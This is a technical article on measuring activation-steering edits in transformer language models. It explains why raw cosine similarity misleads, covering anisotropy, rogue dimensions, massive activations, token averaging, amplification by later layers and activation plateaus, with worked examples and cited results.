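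Ethayarajh found that words in the same sentence had high cosines with one another in GPT-2's upper layers, but random words from different sentences scored just as high. The high cosines alone therefore did not show that the sentence had shaped all its words. A baseline from random pairs is enough when the question is only how large a similarity is. It cannot show whether v points in a direction in which real inputs differ, and it does not replace a comparison with μ subtracted from both states, which has its own difficulties and is covered in a later section.

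### Where the offset comes from

Most explanations of anisotropy concern token embeddings, the vectors that a model stores for every token in its vocabulary. The residual stream starts with an input embedding. The model then scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of that token's output embedding and the final hidden state. Many models use the same embeddings for input and output.

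One explanation for the shared direction is how training changes the output embeddings. A step of plain gradient descent adds a multiple of (1 − pᵢ)f to the correct token's embedding, moving it towards f, and subtracts the same multiple of pᵢf from every other embedding, moving it away from f. Here f is the final hidden state and pᵢ is the probability that the model gives token i. A rare token is almost never the correct one, so nearly every step pushes its embedding away from f. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, credit this explanation to earlier work by Gao and colleagues and by Biś and colleagues, who held that these repeated pushes make all the embeddings drift in a common direction. *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens* (2021) supports the explanation with an experiment in which freezing the embeddings of rare tokens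 during training reduced the problem for the whole vocabulary.

Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, object that this account is incomplete because the pushes cancel. Take a vocabulary of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, where the first is correct. The three updates are proportional to +0.5f, −0.3f and −0.2f, which sum to zero, so the individual embeddings move but their mean does not. This holds for any vocabulary because the probabilities sum to one, so plain gradient descent cannot produce a common shift.

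Most language models are trained with Adam, an optimiser that divides each update by the square root of a running average of past squared gradients. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk found that this average is roughly proportional to how often a token occurs, so rare tokens take larger steps. If the third token in the example is rare and Adam triples its update, the sum becomes 0.5f − 0.3f − 0.6f = −0.4f, and the mean moves away from f.

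To test this, they trained models of 125 to 760 million parameters twice, once with ordinary Adam and once with a version that uses the same average for every token's embedding. The norm of the mean embedding was 0.63 to 0.82 times the average embedding norm with ordinary Adam, and 0.01 to 0.03 times with the modified version. This is strong evidence that Adam causes the shift in embeddings, at least at that scale. It also fits the freezing experiment, since a frozen embedding takes no oversized steps. In a follow-up, *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026) attribute the shift to the embeddings' role at the output rather than the input.

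However, steering usually changes a hidden state about halfway through the model, and the embedding results explain that state only indirectly. Adler and colleagues measured the norm of the mean in GPT-2 as 2.4 before the first layer and 34.8 after it, so the layers add a much larger offset than the embeddings supply. The embeddings could still influence what the layers learn to add, but none of these studies has shown that they do.

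Godey and colleagues examined hidden states directly and argue that rare tokens cannot be the whole cause. They found marked anisotropy in models that read and predict characters or bytes, whose vocabularies are too small to include rare words. They also found it in speech transformers, where the average cosine was at least 0.2 in every layer of every model they tested, and in several image transformers, though not in two others. Most convolutional image networks, which have no attention, showed little anisotropy.

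Godey and colleagues suggest that the offset arises from attention itself. An attention head weights tokens using dot products between vectors called queries and keys, both computed from the hidden states. During the training of a BERT model, the average query and the average key drifted along the same line, in the same or opposite directions, while attention concentrated on fewer tokens. Godey and colleagues suggest that training favours such sharp attention and that the offset comes with it. The two changes did happen together, but the researchers did not block the drift to see whether attention stayed diffuse, so it is unclear which caused the other.

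Evidence that feed-forward steps increase the offset also comes from a newer model, Qwen3-0.6B. In *The Curse and Blessing of Mean Bias in FP4-Quantized LLM Training*, Cao, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured the ratio of the mean's norm to the root-mean-square norm of the activations during training. The ratio generally rose, most clearly in the early and middle layers. At an early checkpoint, both attention and feed-forward steps increased it. Late in training, feed-forward steps caused most of the increase, while attention mainly changed the direction of the mean. Some of these measurements come from vectors inside a layer, such as the input to a feed-forward step, so the offset in the residual stream itself may be larger or smaller.

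## How a few very large coordinates raise cosine

In some models, a few coordinates make up most of the offset that activations from unrelated inputs share. These coordinates can keep the cosine near one even when all the others change a lot.

Two kinds of large coordinates can distort the cosine similarity between activations before and after steering. A rogue dimension is a coordinate whose large offset or variance lets it dominate cosine similarity across many tokens, so it can distort the comparison at most positions. A massive activation is an extremely large value in a fixed coordinate at a few particular tokens, such as the first token of a text. It distorts the comparison only at those tokens, but the distortion there can be extreme.

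### Cosine as a sum over coordinates

The dot product is a sum over coordinates, so the cosine is one too. Coordinate i contributes

hᵢ h′ᵢ / (‖h‖ ‖h′‖)

and all the contributions add up to the raw cosine. If steering leaves coordinate i alone, its contribution is hᵢ² divided by the two norms. This is positive whether the coordinate is 100 or −100, and a coordinate ten times as large as another contributes a hundred times as much.

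Suppose h has norm 1,000 and one of its coordinates is 995. The other coordinates together have norm √(1,000² − 995²), or about 99.9. Now add a steering vector of length 50 that lies entirely in those other coordinates and is perpendicular to h. The norm of h′ is about 1,001.2, and the raw cosine splits as follows:

large coordinate: 995² / (1,000 × 1,001.2) ≈ 0.9888

all other coordinates: 99.9² / (1,000 × 1,001.2) ≈ 0.0100

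raw cosine ≈ 0.9988

Dropping the large coordinate from both vectors leaves norms of 99.9 and 111.7 and a cosine of about 0.89. The angle grows from 2.9 degrees to 26.6 degrees. Much more drastic changes to the other coordinates also leave a high raw cosine:

| Change to all the other coordinates | Raw cosine | Cosine without the large coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Add a perpendicular vector of length 50 | 0.9988 | 0.89 |
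| Set them to zero | 0.995 | Undefined |
| Replace them with perpendicular values of the same norm | 0.990 | 0 |
| Reverse every sign | 0.980 | −1 |

A long component that both vectors share along one direction raises their cosine, whether or not that direction is a coordinate axis. Rotating both vectors in the same way could spread the 995 over all the coordinates, so that none stood out, but the cosine would stay the same. The component is easier to find when it lies along a coordinate axis.

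In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) asked why large values line up with the axes, since a transformer's layers could in principle use any rotated set of axes equally well. They trained models with a fixed random rotation between the residual stream and the layers. These models performed as well as ordinary ones, and their residual streams had no outlying coordinates. The researchers provisionally attribute the outliers to Adam, the optimiser also implicated in the shift of the mean embedding, because it rescales updates separately for each coordinate. In a model with rotated axes, a researcher would find no large coordinates to drop, even if the activations still shared a large component along one direction.

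### Rogue dimensions

William Timkey and Marten van Schijndel introduced the term "rogue dimensions" in *All Bark and No Bite*. They ran 85,000 tokens of Wikipedia text through GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, drew 500,000 random pairs of tokens, and calculated how much each coordinate contributed to the average cosine. All four models have 12 layers and 768 coordinates, so each coordinate would contribute 0.13 per cent of the total if they all contributed equally.

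| Model and layer | Average cosine between random tokens | Share from the largest contributor | Share from the largest three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 6 | 0.485 | 35.1% | 73.6% |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 97.2% |
| BERT, layer 6 | 0.382 | 79.2% | 80.1% |
| BERT, layer 12 | 0.370 | 68.6% | 69.6% |
| RoBERTa, layer 6 | 0.679 | 74.5% | 95.5% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 94.5% |
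| XLNet, layer 6 | 0.514 | 90.8% | 91.3% |
| XLNet, layer 12 | 0.884 | 97.3% | 97.8% |

The most extreme case was layer 11 of XLNet, where the average cosine was 0.981 and one coordinate accounted for 99.6 per cent of it. In XLNet's final layer, the top coordinate averaged 180, while the others averaged −0.084 with a standard deviation of 0.77. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed the five coordinates that contributed most, the average cosine fell to 0.25 or less in every layer of every model.

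These shares give a rough idea of how much rogue dimensions would distort a steering check. For example, an edit might be perpendicular to the activation, leave the rogue dimensions unchanged and give a raw cosine of 0.99. If those dimensions have similar values at every token, dropping the top three in layer 6 of GPT-2 lowers the cosine only to about 0.985, while dropping a single coordinate in layer 11 of XLNet lowers it to about 0.73, because that coordinate accounts for nearly all of the cosine.

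A coordinate can also dominate cosine similarity without raising the average cosine between unrelated tokens. If it is 100 at half of all tokens and −100 at the rest, its contributions cancel on average, but it largely determines which tokens have high cosines with each other. To test for this, Timkey and van Schijndel compared the cosines of the same token pairs with and without the top coordinates. In XLNet's final layer, the cosines computed without one coordinate explained only 2.8 per cent of the variance in the original cosines. In layer 6 of GPT-2, the cosines computed without three coordinates explained 68 per cent.

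A coordinate with a large value that changes between inputs raises the before-and-after cosine just as a constant one does, because the same value appears in both h and h′ and adds its positive square to the dot product. An average cosine between unrelated inputs would not reveal this coordinate. Someone who compared a raw cosine of 0.99 with that low baseline might therefore conclude that the edit was small, even though this one coordinate had produced most of the 0.99.

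Timkey and van Schijndel also tested whether the model's predictions depend on the coordinates that dominate cosine. They set one coordinate at a time to zero and measured how much the model's predicted word probabilities changed. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, zeroing the dominant coordinates barely changed the predictions. The mismatch between influence on cosine and influence on predictions was milder in BERT. Dominant coordinates often affected predictions more than ordinary ones did, but not in proportion to their share of the cosine.

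The experiment removed a coordinate by setting its gain and bias in a normalisation step to zero. In GPT-2, this happens after the coordinate has contributed to the standard deviation that divides all the others. The experiment therefore shows how much the model uses the coordinate's own value, but not how the coordinate's size affects the rest of the vector.

Standardising the activations, which means subtracting the mean and dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation, made the cosines between words agree better with human ratings of similarity in nearly every layer. The other coordinates already contained this information. But the four models are small and date from 2018 and 2019, so their exact shares are weak evidence about the models that researchers steer today.

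### Massive activations

Newer models have individual values far larger than XLNet's 180. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) call a value massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude across all tokens in the layer's hidden state. In Llama 2 7B, the largest value they list is 2,622 and the median is 0.2. At most four of the roughly 40,000 values in that model's hidden state for a short sentence are massive.

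In Llama 2 7B, these values occur only in coordinates 1415 and 2533, at the starting token and at the first full stop or line break. They appear in layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30. In Llama 2 13B and GPT-2, only the starting token has them. In Mistral-7B and Llama 2 70B, they also occur at other punctuation and at words with little meaning of their own, such as "and" and "of".

Massive activations are distinct from outlier features, which are coordinates with magnitudes above 6 at many tokens and layers. Sun and colleagues found 10 outlier features in Llama 2 7B and 25 in Llama 2 13B, and none of these coordinates had massive activations. A coordinate could meet their threshold with large values at only 6 per cent of tokens, so the counts do not show that outlier features dominate the cosine at a typical token.

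The massive values also vary little from text to text. Over 100 sequences, the two largest in Llama 2 7B averaged 2,557 and −1,507, with standard deviations of 141 and 83, each 5.5 per cent of the average's size. In Llama 2 13B, both percentages are about 1. Equal percentages are consistent with a state whose length changes slightly while its direction stays the same, although the averages alone are not enough to establish this.

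Sun and colleagues changed the massive values at the layer where they first appear to find out what they do. Setting them to zero in Llama 2 7B raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.47 to infinity and cut average accuracy on five benchmarks from 68.95 to 36.75 per cent. Zeroing the same number of ordinary values did no harm. Setting the massive values to their averages over 100 sequences left perplexity at 5.47 and accuracy at 68.94 per cent.

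Sun and colleagues conclude that massive activations work as fixed biases, constants that the model depends on but that carry no information about the particular text. In later layers, attention concentrates on the tokens that have these activations, and those tokens make nearly the same contribution to the attention output at every position.

Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the test on many more models and found that zeroing does not harm all of them. They also added the special token that usually marks the start of a text, which the original experiments had left out by default. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text for some of the models they tested.

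| Model | Unchanged | Massive values set to zero | Massive values set to their means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26,200,000 | 4.99 |
| Llama 2 7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 101.73 | 8.05 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 | 5.49 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 | 10.99 |

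Replacing the massive activations with their means worked for every model in this table, but the effect of setting them to zero ranged from nothing to total collapse. Owen and colleagues found no clear indicator of which models zeroing would harm, and they found no massive activations in OLMo-2-7B.

They also corrected the account of where massive activations occur. In Gemma-7B and the two Gemma-2 models, these activations appeared only when the text began with the start token. In Falcon-7B and two Gemma-3 models, they also occurred at words such as "polished" and "cold", which are neither punctuation nor low in meaning. In several Gemma models, the activations kept growing with depth instead of staying constant. Anyone checking a steering edit therefore has to look for the affected tokens in the model being steered, with the same start token that the steering run uses.

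Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, traced the large values to one layer in each model, where the feed-forward step and the normalisation before it together amplify the token's state several hundredfold. This is layer 7 in Qwen3-8B, layer 6 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 2 in Mistral-7B. The residual stream then carries the large values to later layers.

The raw cosine at that token therefore depends heavily on whether the edit is made before or after this layer. If the layer makes the state a hundred times longer, adding a perpendicular vector that would give a cosine of 0.89 before the layer gives 0.99999 after it.

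Shi and colleagues also compared first-token states across prompts from different tasks in Qwen3-4B. This model does not put a special token at the start, so the first token could differ between prompts. After layer 7, the states still pointed in nearly the same direction for every prompt, and this direction barely changed in later layers.

*Activation Quantization of Vision Encoders Needs Prefixing Registers* (2025), a paper on image models, explains such agreement with a simple argument. If two vectors share one coordinate with value C, their directions converge as C grows. When their remaining parts are perpendicular and both have norm r, the cosine is C² / (C² + r²). With C = 995 and r = 99.9, the cosine is 0.990, even though the vectors share nothing else.

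### Averaging over tokens

Researchers who steer a whole prompt often want one cosine similarity for all its positions. Including the first token combines a state whose direction hardly changes with many whose directions do. How much this affects the result depends on whether the researchers average before or after computing the cosine.

Suppose a prompt has ten tokens. The first token's state has norm 3,000, close to what the two massive values in Llama 2 7B would give. The other nine states have norm 20, a value chosen only for illustration. Steering adds the same vector to every state. This vector has length 10 and is perpendicular to all ten states.

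| Comparison | Cosine |
|---|---|
| One of the nine ordinary tokens | 0.894 |
| The first token | 0.99999 |
| The average of the ten cosines | 0.905 |
| The cosine between the average states before and after | 0.9994 |

When the cosines are averaged across tokens, the first token raises the result only slightly, and less in longer texts. When the states are averaged first, it raises the result much more, because it accounts for nearly all of the average vector's length. In this example the cosine is then 0.9994, even though nine of the ten states turned by 26.6 degrees.

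Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, ran into this problem when comparing the representations of different words. In an early test, averaging the states over all tokens gave cosines of about 1.000 for essentially any pair of words, even random ones, because one token near the start dominated the average. He excluded the first position from then on. The study is small, but Timkey and van Schijndel found a similar pattern in GPT-2, an older model. In layers 2 to 11, pairs of tokens in the first position had an average cosine above 0.99, compared with 0.623 for tokens elsewhere.

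Positions that the edit skips also raise the average cosine. Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026), in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, added or removed negation in translations by steering only the tokens of the source sentence, not the instruction or the generated text. If both runs contain the same text, the raw cosine at every skipped position in the steered layer is exactly one. An average over the full text would then depend on the length of the instruction as well as on the edit.

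### Whether large coordinates belong in the comparison

A reasonable objection to dropping large coordinates is that they are part of how the model works, since Llama 2 7B's performance collapses without its massive activations. The next layer also receives them along with everything else, so a cosine that omits them compares vectors that no layer receives as input.

Shi and colleagues also found evidence that the coordinates matter. In a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, they masked the largest values in the first token's input to the attention layers. Accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning with two options per question, fell from 80.3 to 49.2 per cent, which is no better than guessing. Masking all of that token's input gave almost the same score, 49.4 per cent.

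Massive activations are also hard to remove by changing the architecture. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes an attempt to make them unnecessary in models of 160 and 290 million parameters by adding a separate, protected channel for the model's answer. Training produced the same kind of outlier at the start token inside the new channel, and pressure to keep the channel sparse made the outlier larger. The paper presents this as evidence that massive activations have a function and are not an accident of the residual stream.

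These results show that the models need the massive values to be present. But replacing them with fixed averages barely hurt performance in any of the models in the table, so their variation from text to text hardly matters. As with the shared mean, the information that distinguishes one text from another must be in the rest of the vector. If an edit leaves the large coordinates alone, their contribution to the cosine therefore shows only that these constants are still in place, and doesn't measure how much of the model's computation is intact.

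The zeroing experiments also show that the size of a change does not determine how much it matters. If a state has 5,000 coordinates, one of them 1,000 times the median magnitude and the rest following a bell curve, setting the large one to zero leaves a raw cosine of about 0.1. In Phi-4, zeroing the massive values raised perplexity only from 6.08 to 6.23, while the same operation ruined Llama 2 7B. A huge rotation at a few tokens can therefore be nearly harmless in one model and disastrous in another, and cosine cannot distinguish the two cases.

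Some models work without the large values. Owen and colleagues trained versions of a one-billion-parameter Llama model with a different normalisation step and a limit on the spread of the weights. The largest activation fell from 1,416 to 45, while average accuracy over several tasks stayed at 50.3 per cent. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) cites earlier work in which Park and colleagues changed the optimiser and trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model that lacked the usual outliers. These results are compatible with the large values having a real function, since attention in the modified Llama model still concentrated on a few tokens, though less strongly. But the same edit could produce a much lower cosine in the modified model than in the original, even though the two perform equally well.

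The next layer may not receive the large coordinate at full strength, because RMSNorm's learned gains can shrink it. In the example with norm 1,000, a gain of 0.01 on the large coordinate and 1 on all the others would shrink the large coordinate from 995 to about 10. The cosine between the layer's inputs before and after steering would then be about 0.90, not 0.9988. Shi and colleagues argue that at the first token, the gains before attention mainly amplify the coordinates that already dominate, so the gains may do little to lower the cosine there. At other tokens, and for rogue dimensions, the effect depends on the model's gains.

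The objection holds for edits that change the large coordinates themselves. In the same example, adding 50 to the coordinate at 995 leaves a raw cosine of 0.99999, and dropping that coordinate raises the cosine to exactly one. A researcher looking only at these cosines would miss the change, even though the model may depend on that coordinate's value. Researchers therefore need to report the change in each large coordinate separately, alongside a cosine over the remaining coordinates. They can then compare each change with how much that coordinate normally varies.

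## Why a small angle can change the output, or leave it unchanged

Cosine similarity better reflects how far an edit moves an activation when the shared mean and the largest coordinates are removed first. The effect on the text still depends on the later layers, which can amplify a small rotation or cancel it.

### How a small rotation becomes a different text

A layer multiplies the normalised residual stream by weight matrices, which means taking its dot product with each row w. Apart from a small change in the normalisation, adding v changes this dot product in proportion to w · v. A row perpendicular to v gives the same result as before, however long v is, while a row parallel to v is affected by the full length of v. The raw cosine does not show which rows v aligns with.

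A steering vector puts its whole length into one direction, whereas an activation usually spreads its length over many. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 coordinates. The squared norm of h is the sum of its squared projections on any 4,096 perpendicular directions, so a typical projection on a random direction is 1/√4,096, or 1/64, of the norm. An edit perpendicular to h that leaves a raw cosine of 0.99 has length 0.1425‖h‖, about nine times as much:

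0.1425 / (1/64) ≈ 9.1

Suppose a neuron in the next feed-forward step switches on only when its input exceeds 3. RMSNorm with gains of one rescales the stream to length 64, so a weight row of length one in a random direction typically gives an input of about 1 or −1. If the row points along v, the input is 0 before the edit because h and v are perpendicular. After the edit it is about 9, so the neuron switches on. For a neuron with a random row, the input changes by only about 0.14, so most of the layer computes nearly the same thing as before.

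Nine standard deviations is probably too high for real steering vectors, because activations vary more along directions that matter to a model than along random ones. A contrastive steering vector is a difference between average activations, so ordinary text also moves activations along it. If the standard deviation along the steering vector is ten times that along a random direction, the edit is slightly shorter than one standard deviation, and the steered state is within the normal range in that direction.

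Activations can vary this much along only a few perpendicular directions, though. Across a full set of perpendicular directions, the squared spreads add up to the average squared length of x, the activation h minus its mean. This sum cannot exceed the average squared length of h. If the length of h is similar from token to token, at most 49 of the 4,096 directions can have a spread as large as 0.1425‖h‖, because 1/0.1425² ≈ 49. If the mean is also 95 per cent as long as the activation, at most four can. A steering vector may well lie along one of these directions, so we have to measure the spread along v to know how unusual the edit is.

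Later layers can enlarge the difference. A neuron that switches on adds its output vector to the residual stream, and this vector can be longer than the edit that triggered it. Attention weights depend on the exponential of each token's score, which is computed from the dot product of a query and a key, so adding 2 to one token's score multiplies its weight relative to the other tokens by about 7.4. These changes then feed into all the remaining layers.

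A slight difference after the last layer can change which word the model chooses. Suppose two words have probabilities of 0.40 and 0.39. Their logits, the scores that the model converts into probabilities, differ by only ln(0.40/0.39) ≈ 0.025. If the edit raises the second word's logit by 0.05, a model that always picks the most likely word switches to the second word. If the probabilities are 0.98 and 0.01, the logits differ by about 4.6, and the same edit leaves the choice unchanged.

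Steering usually repeats the edit at every token. If each edit has an independent 1 per cent chance of changing the chosen token, the chance of at least one change in a 100-token answer is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. After the first change, the steered and unsteered runs continue from different text. Attention also lets each new token draw on all the earlier steered positions, so the effects can build up even while the text stays the same. A raw cosine at the edited layer measures neither effect, even when averaged over many tokens.

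### An essential layer with a cosine near one

Evidence of amplification in trained models comes from work on the vectors that whole layers add to the stream. In *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026) examined the assumption, shared by Men and colleagues, that a layer contributes little if its output has a high cosine with its input. They tested a score equal to one minus this cosine, averaged over tokens, so a low score means a cosine near one.

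Their Theorem 1 shows that a layer with a very low score can be indispensable. For any set of distinct labelled texts and any positive number ε, however small, there is a transformer that labels every text correctly, in which one layer has a score of exactly ε and all the others score higher. Removing that layer makes the transformer label every text wrongly.

The construction requires two conditions. Later layers must amplify the small change, which Hinostroza and colleagues call a snowball effect. The vectors must also contain coordinates that do not affect the answer, so that other layers can score highly by making large changes to those coordinates alone.

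A simplified version of the proof needs only three coordinates. The network answers A if the first coordinate is larger than the second and B otherwise, and the correct answer is always A. Layer 1 adds 10 to the third coordinate. Layer 2 adds 1 to the first. Layer 3 multiplies the first coordinate by 11 and subtracts 10 from the third. The numbers are illustrative, and the table leaves out normalisation. Hinostroza and colleagues argue that suitable gains and biases can cancel it.

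| Stage | With layer 2 | Without layer 2 | Cosine between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | 1 |
| After layer 1 | (0, 1, 10) | (0, 1, 10) | 1 |
| After layer 2, or where it would be | (1, 1, 10) | (0, 1, 10) | 0.995 |
| After layer 3 | (11, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | 0.09 |
| Answer | A | B | |

Layer 2 turns the vector by only 5.7 degrees, but the answer depends entirely on that layer. The third coordinate acts like a rogue dimension, keeping the cosine high while contributing nothing to the answer. Once layer 3 removes that coordinate and amplifies the first, the two runs are 85 degrees apart. Adding the steering vector (1, 0, 0) to a network without layer 2 would have the same effect as layer 2, so a steering edit with a cosine near one can reverse an answer. The theorem does not show how often trained networks behave this way.

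To test the score, Hinostroza and colleagues removed layers one at a time from Pythia, Mistral and OLMo and measured accuracy on ten datasets of web text, instructions, code, mathematics and multiple-choice questions. Layer 16 of OLMo has a very low score, but removing it cut accuracy by an average of 66 per cent. Accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fell to chance.

Across the 28 middle layers of each model, the correlation between the score and the change in accuracy was −0.46 in Pythia, −0.23 in Mistral and −0.15 in OLMo. The correlations are negative because removing layers with higher scores tended to reduce accuracy more, as the cosine assumption predicts. But squaring the correlations shows that the score accounts for only about 21% of the variation in accuracy change in Pythia, 5% in Mistral and 2% in OLMo.

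Hinostroza and colleagues also ranked the layers by score and by actual loss of accuracy, and the two ranks differed in 93.8 per cent of cases. Exact agreement is a strict test with 28 layers, but random ranks would differ in 96.4 per cent of cases, so the score was hardly better than chance at finding a layer's exact rank. When they counted only the errors they considered substantial, the score still failed in 53.6 per cent of cases.

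The effect of removing a layer also depended on the task, although the cosine scores barely changed from one dataset to another. Without layer 14, OLMo lost about 41 per cent of its accuracy on MathInstruct, a set of mathematics problems, but only about 1 per cent on CodeAlpaca, a set of programming tasks. Removing layer 23 of Mistral raised accuracy on MathInstruct by about 25 per cent and lowered it on CodeAlpaca by about 6 per cent.

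Cosine was still useful for choosing what to remove from a model. Hinostroza and colleagues removed a quarter of Llama-3-8B, choosing what to remove separately for each of eight benchmarks. Average accuracy fell from 70.0 per cent to 59.5 per cent when they used cosine, and to 67.5 per cent when they used their own method, which measures the loss of accuracy directly. Three methods that compare the model's final outputs did no better than cosine, at 57.4 to 59.5 per cent. Cosine took about 9 minutes on average, compared with 4.6 hours for the accuracy method.

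These experiments removed layers rather than adding steering vectors. Each layer's additions and the later layers' responses to them develop together during training, so a layer's addition may have an unusually large effect for its length. A steering vector is the same at every token and may point in a direction that barely affects later layers. The experiments show that short additions can have large effects in trained models, but they don't show whether a typical steering vector does.

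### Steering vectors trained to have an effect

Training is one way to find effective steering vectors. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) froze the weights of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and trained only a vector that they added to the residual stream after one layer. The vector started at zero, and reinforcement learning adjusted it so that the model would answer more mathematics problems correctly. The table gives average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks.

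| What they trained | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14.3% | 11.7% |
| One vector, last layer | 29.4% | 14.7% |
| One vector, second-to-last layer | 36.9% | 20.1% |
| One vector, best layer | 40.1% | 24.7% |
| One vector at every layer | 42.9% | 25.8% |
| All the model's weights | 43.8% | 26.4% |

One vector of a few thousand numbers achieved most of the gain from retraining billions of weights. Some of the gain may come from making word choice less random, since these figures use random sampling and the untrained Qwen model scores 24.8 per cent when it always picks the likeliest token. The vectors also helped in that setting, with the last-layer vector raising accuracy to 38.7 per cent.

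No later layer processes the last-layer vector, so it acts only on the logits of the next token. In the Qwen model, its cosine with the output embedding of "To" was 0.37, more than twenty times what two random directions would typically have. It mainly made "To" more likely as the first token of the answer. When Sinii and colleagues appended "To" to each prompt instead of adding the vector, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three-quarters of the vector's gain. Changing the first token, where the model could have started in several ways, was enough to affect how well it solved the rest of the problem.

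A later layer can add to a steering vector's effect. When Sinii and colleagues took the vector for the Qwen model's second-to-last layer and inserted it after the last layer instead, its effect shrank to roughly that of the last-layer vector. The rest of its gain therefore depended on what the last layer computed from it, mostly in the feed-forward step.

A layer can also weaken an edit. Vectors trained at layers 23 and 24 of the Qwen model reached about 21 per cent, compared with 35.5 per cent at layer 22 and 38.2 per cent at layer 25. Inserting the vector just after the normalisation at the start of layer 25, instead of just before it, removed most of the shortfall.

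Sinii and colleagues also followed the vectors' effects through later layers. At each layer, they subtracted the unsteered hidden state from the steered one for the same input, then took the cosine between this shift and the average shift over the dataset. Like a cosine between two steering vectors, this cosine does not involve h. For a vector added at the first layer of the Qwen model, the average cosine was 0.96 one layer later, 0.54 at layer 8 and 0.31 at layer 25, then rose to 0.57 at the last layer. The shifts had a common direction at every layer, but by the late layers most of each shift was specific to its input.

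The shift soon stopped resembling the vectors trained at later layers. The shift from the first-layer vector had a cosine of 0.31 with the vector trained at the next layer and only 0.02 with the one trained at layer 25. But the average shifts at the last layer were similar wherever the vector was added, with cosines of at least 0.75, except when it was added at the last layer itself. Edits at different layers therefore pushed the output in similar directions, which a comparison at the edited layer would not show.

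Sinii and colleagues do not report the vectors' lengths relative to the hidden states, so we cannot calculate the raw cosines. But their results show that direction matters. At layers 14 and 15, they trained further vectors that had to be perpendicular to the original, and accuracy fell with each one.

### Activation plateaus and error correction

Many small edits have almost no effect. Several studies since 2024 have found that later layers barely respond to small perturbations of ordinary activations. The region around an activation where this holds is called an activation plateau. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, measured how far these plateaus extend in six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters.

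They rotated an activation towards a chosen direction while keeping its norm, so the raw cosine was the cosine of the rotation angle. In most tests they rotated the last token of a five-token prompt at layer 2 and measured how far the activation at the second-to-last layer moved. They recorded the angle at which this movement crossed a threshold, set at half the maximum for the less responsive of two directions. This angle therefore marks a substantial response, not the exact edge of the flat region.

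The effect of a given angle depended heavily on the direction of the change. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured the response by the change in next-token probabilities, some directions were up to about 70 times as responsive as others. In Gemma-2-9B, the directions for wealth and gender changed the later layer's activations more than random directions did at every angle, on at least 63 per cent of prompts but not on all of them.

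Moderate rotations in these directions could change the text. Given the opening "The other day I met someone who", unsteered Gemma-2-9B wrote about a person interested in moving to Austin. After a 20-degree rotation towards the feminine direction, which leaves a raw cosine of 0.94, it wrote about a woman wearing earrings. After a 30-degree rotation towards poverty, with a cosine of 0.87, it wrote about someone with no money for food. Each example is a single sampled completion, so they don't show how often such changes occur.

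One explanation for plateaus is error correction. Researchers commonly assume that language models use superposition, meaning they represent more features than they have dimensions. The feature directions then cannot all be perpendicular, so an active feature causes small false readings on others. If the cosine between two feature directions is 1/64, a strength of 10 on one gives a false reading of about 0.16 on the other. A network that computes with these features has to suppress these small values while keeping the large ones.

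A threshold would filter out small false readings. If a neuron gives no output for inputs below 1, a false reading of 0.16 has no effect, and neither does a steering edit of length 0.5 along the neuron's feature. An edit of length 1.2 along that feature exceeds the threshold. But if the same edit is split equally between two perpendicular features, each component has length about 0.85, and neither exceeds it. Error correction should therefore make later layers respond more to an edit along one feature than to an edit of the same length spread across several.

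To test this, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim modelled the response to an edit v as

response = F(w₁ |f₁ · v|ᵖ + w₂ |f₂ · v|ᵖ + …)

where f₁, f₂ and so on are directions of length one, each w is a direction's sensitivity, and F is some function of the sum. For two equally sensitive directions, p = 2 means that an equal mixture crosses the threshold at the same angle as either direction alone. When p is above 2, the mixture has to turn further.

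| Direction in Gemma-2-9B | Average p |
|---|---|
| Contrastive, from matched pairs of prompts | 2.42 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 2.28 |
| Optimised to change a later layer as much as possible | 2.21 |
| Differences between randomly paired activations | 2.05 |
| Main directions in which activations vary | 2.03 |
| Random | 2.03 |

The first three rows are candidates for features that the model uses, and the other three are controls. The contrastive result held in all six models, at other layers, and with plain addition instead of rotation. The evidence for the optimised directions is weaker, because their 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 2.01 to 2.42 and so almost includes 2.

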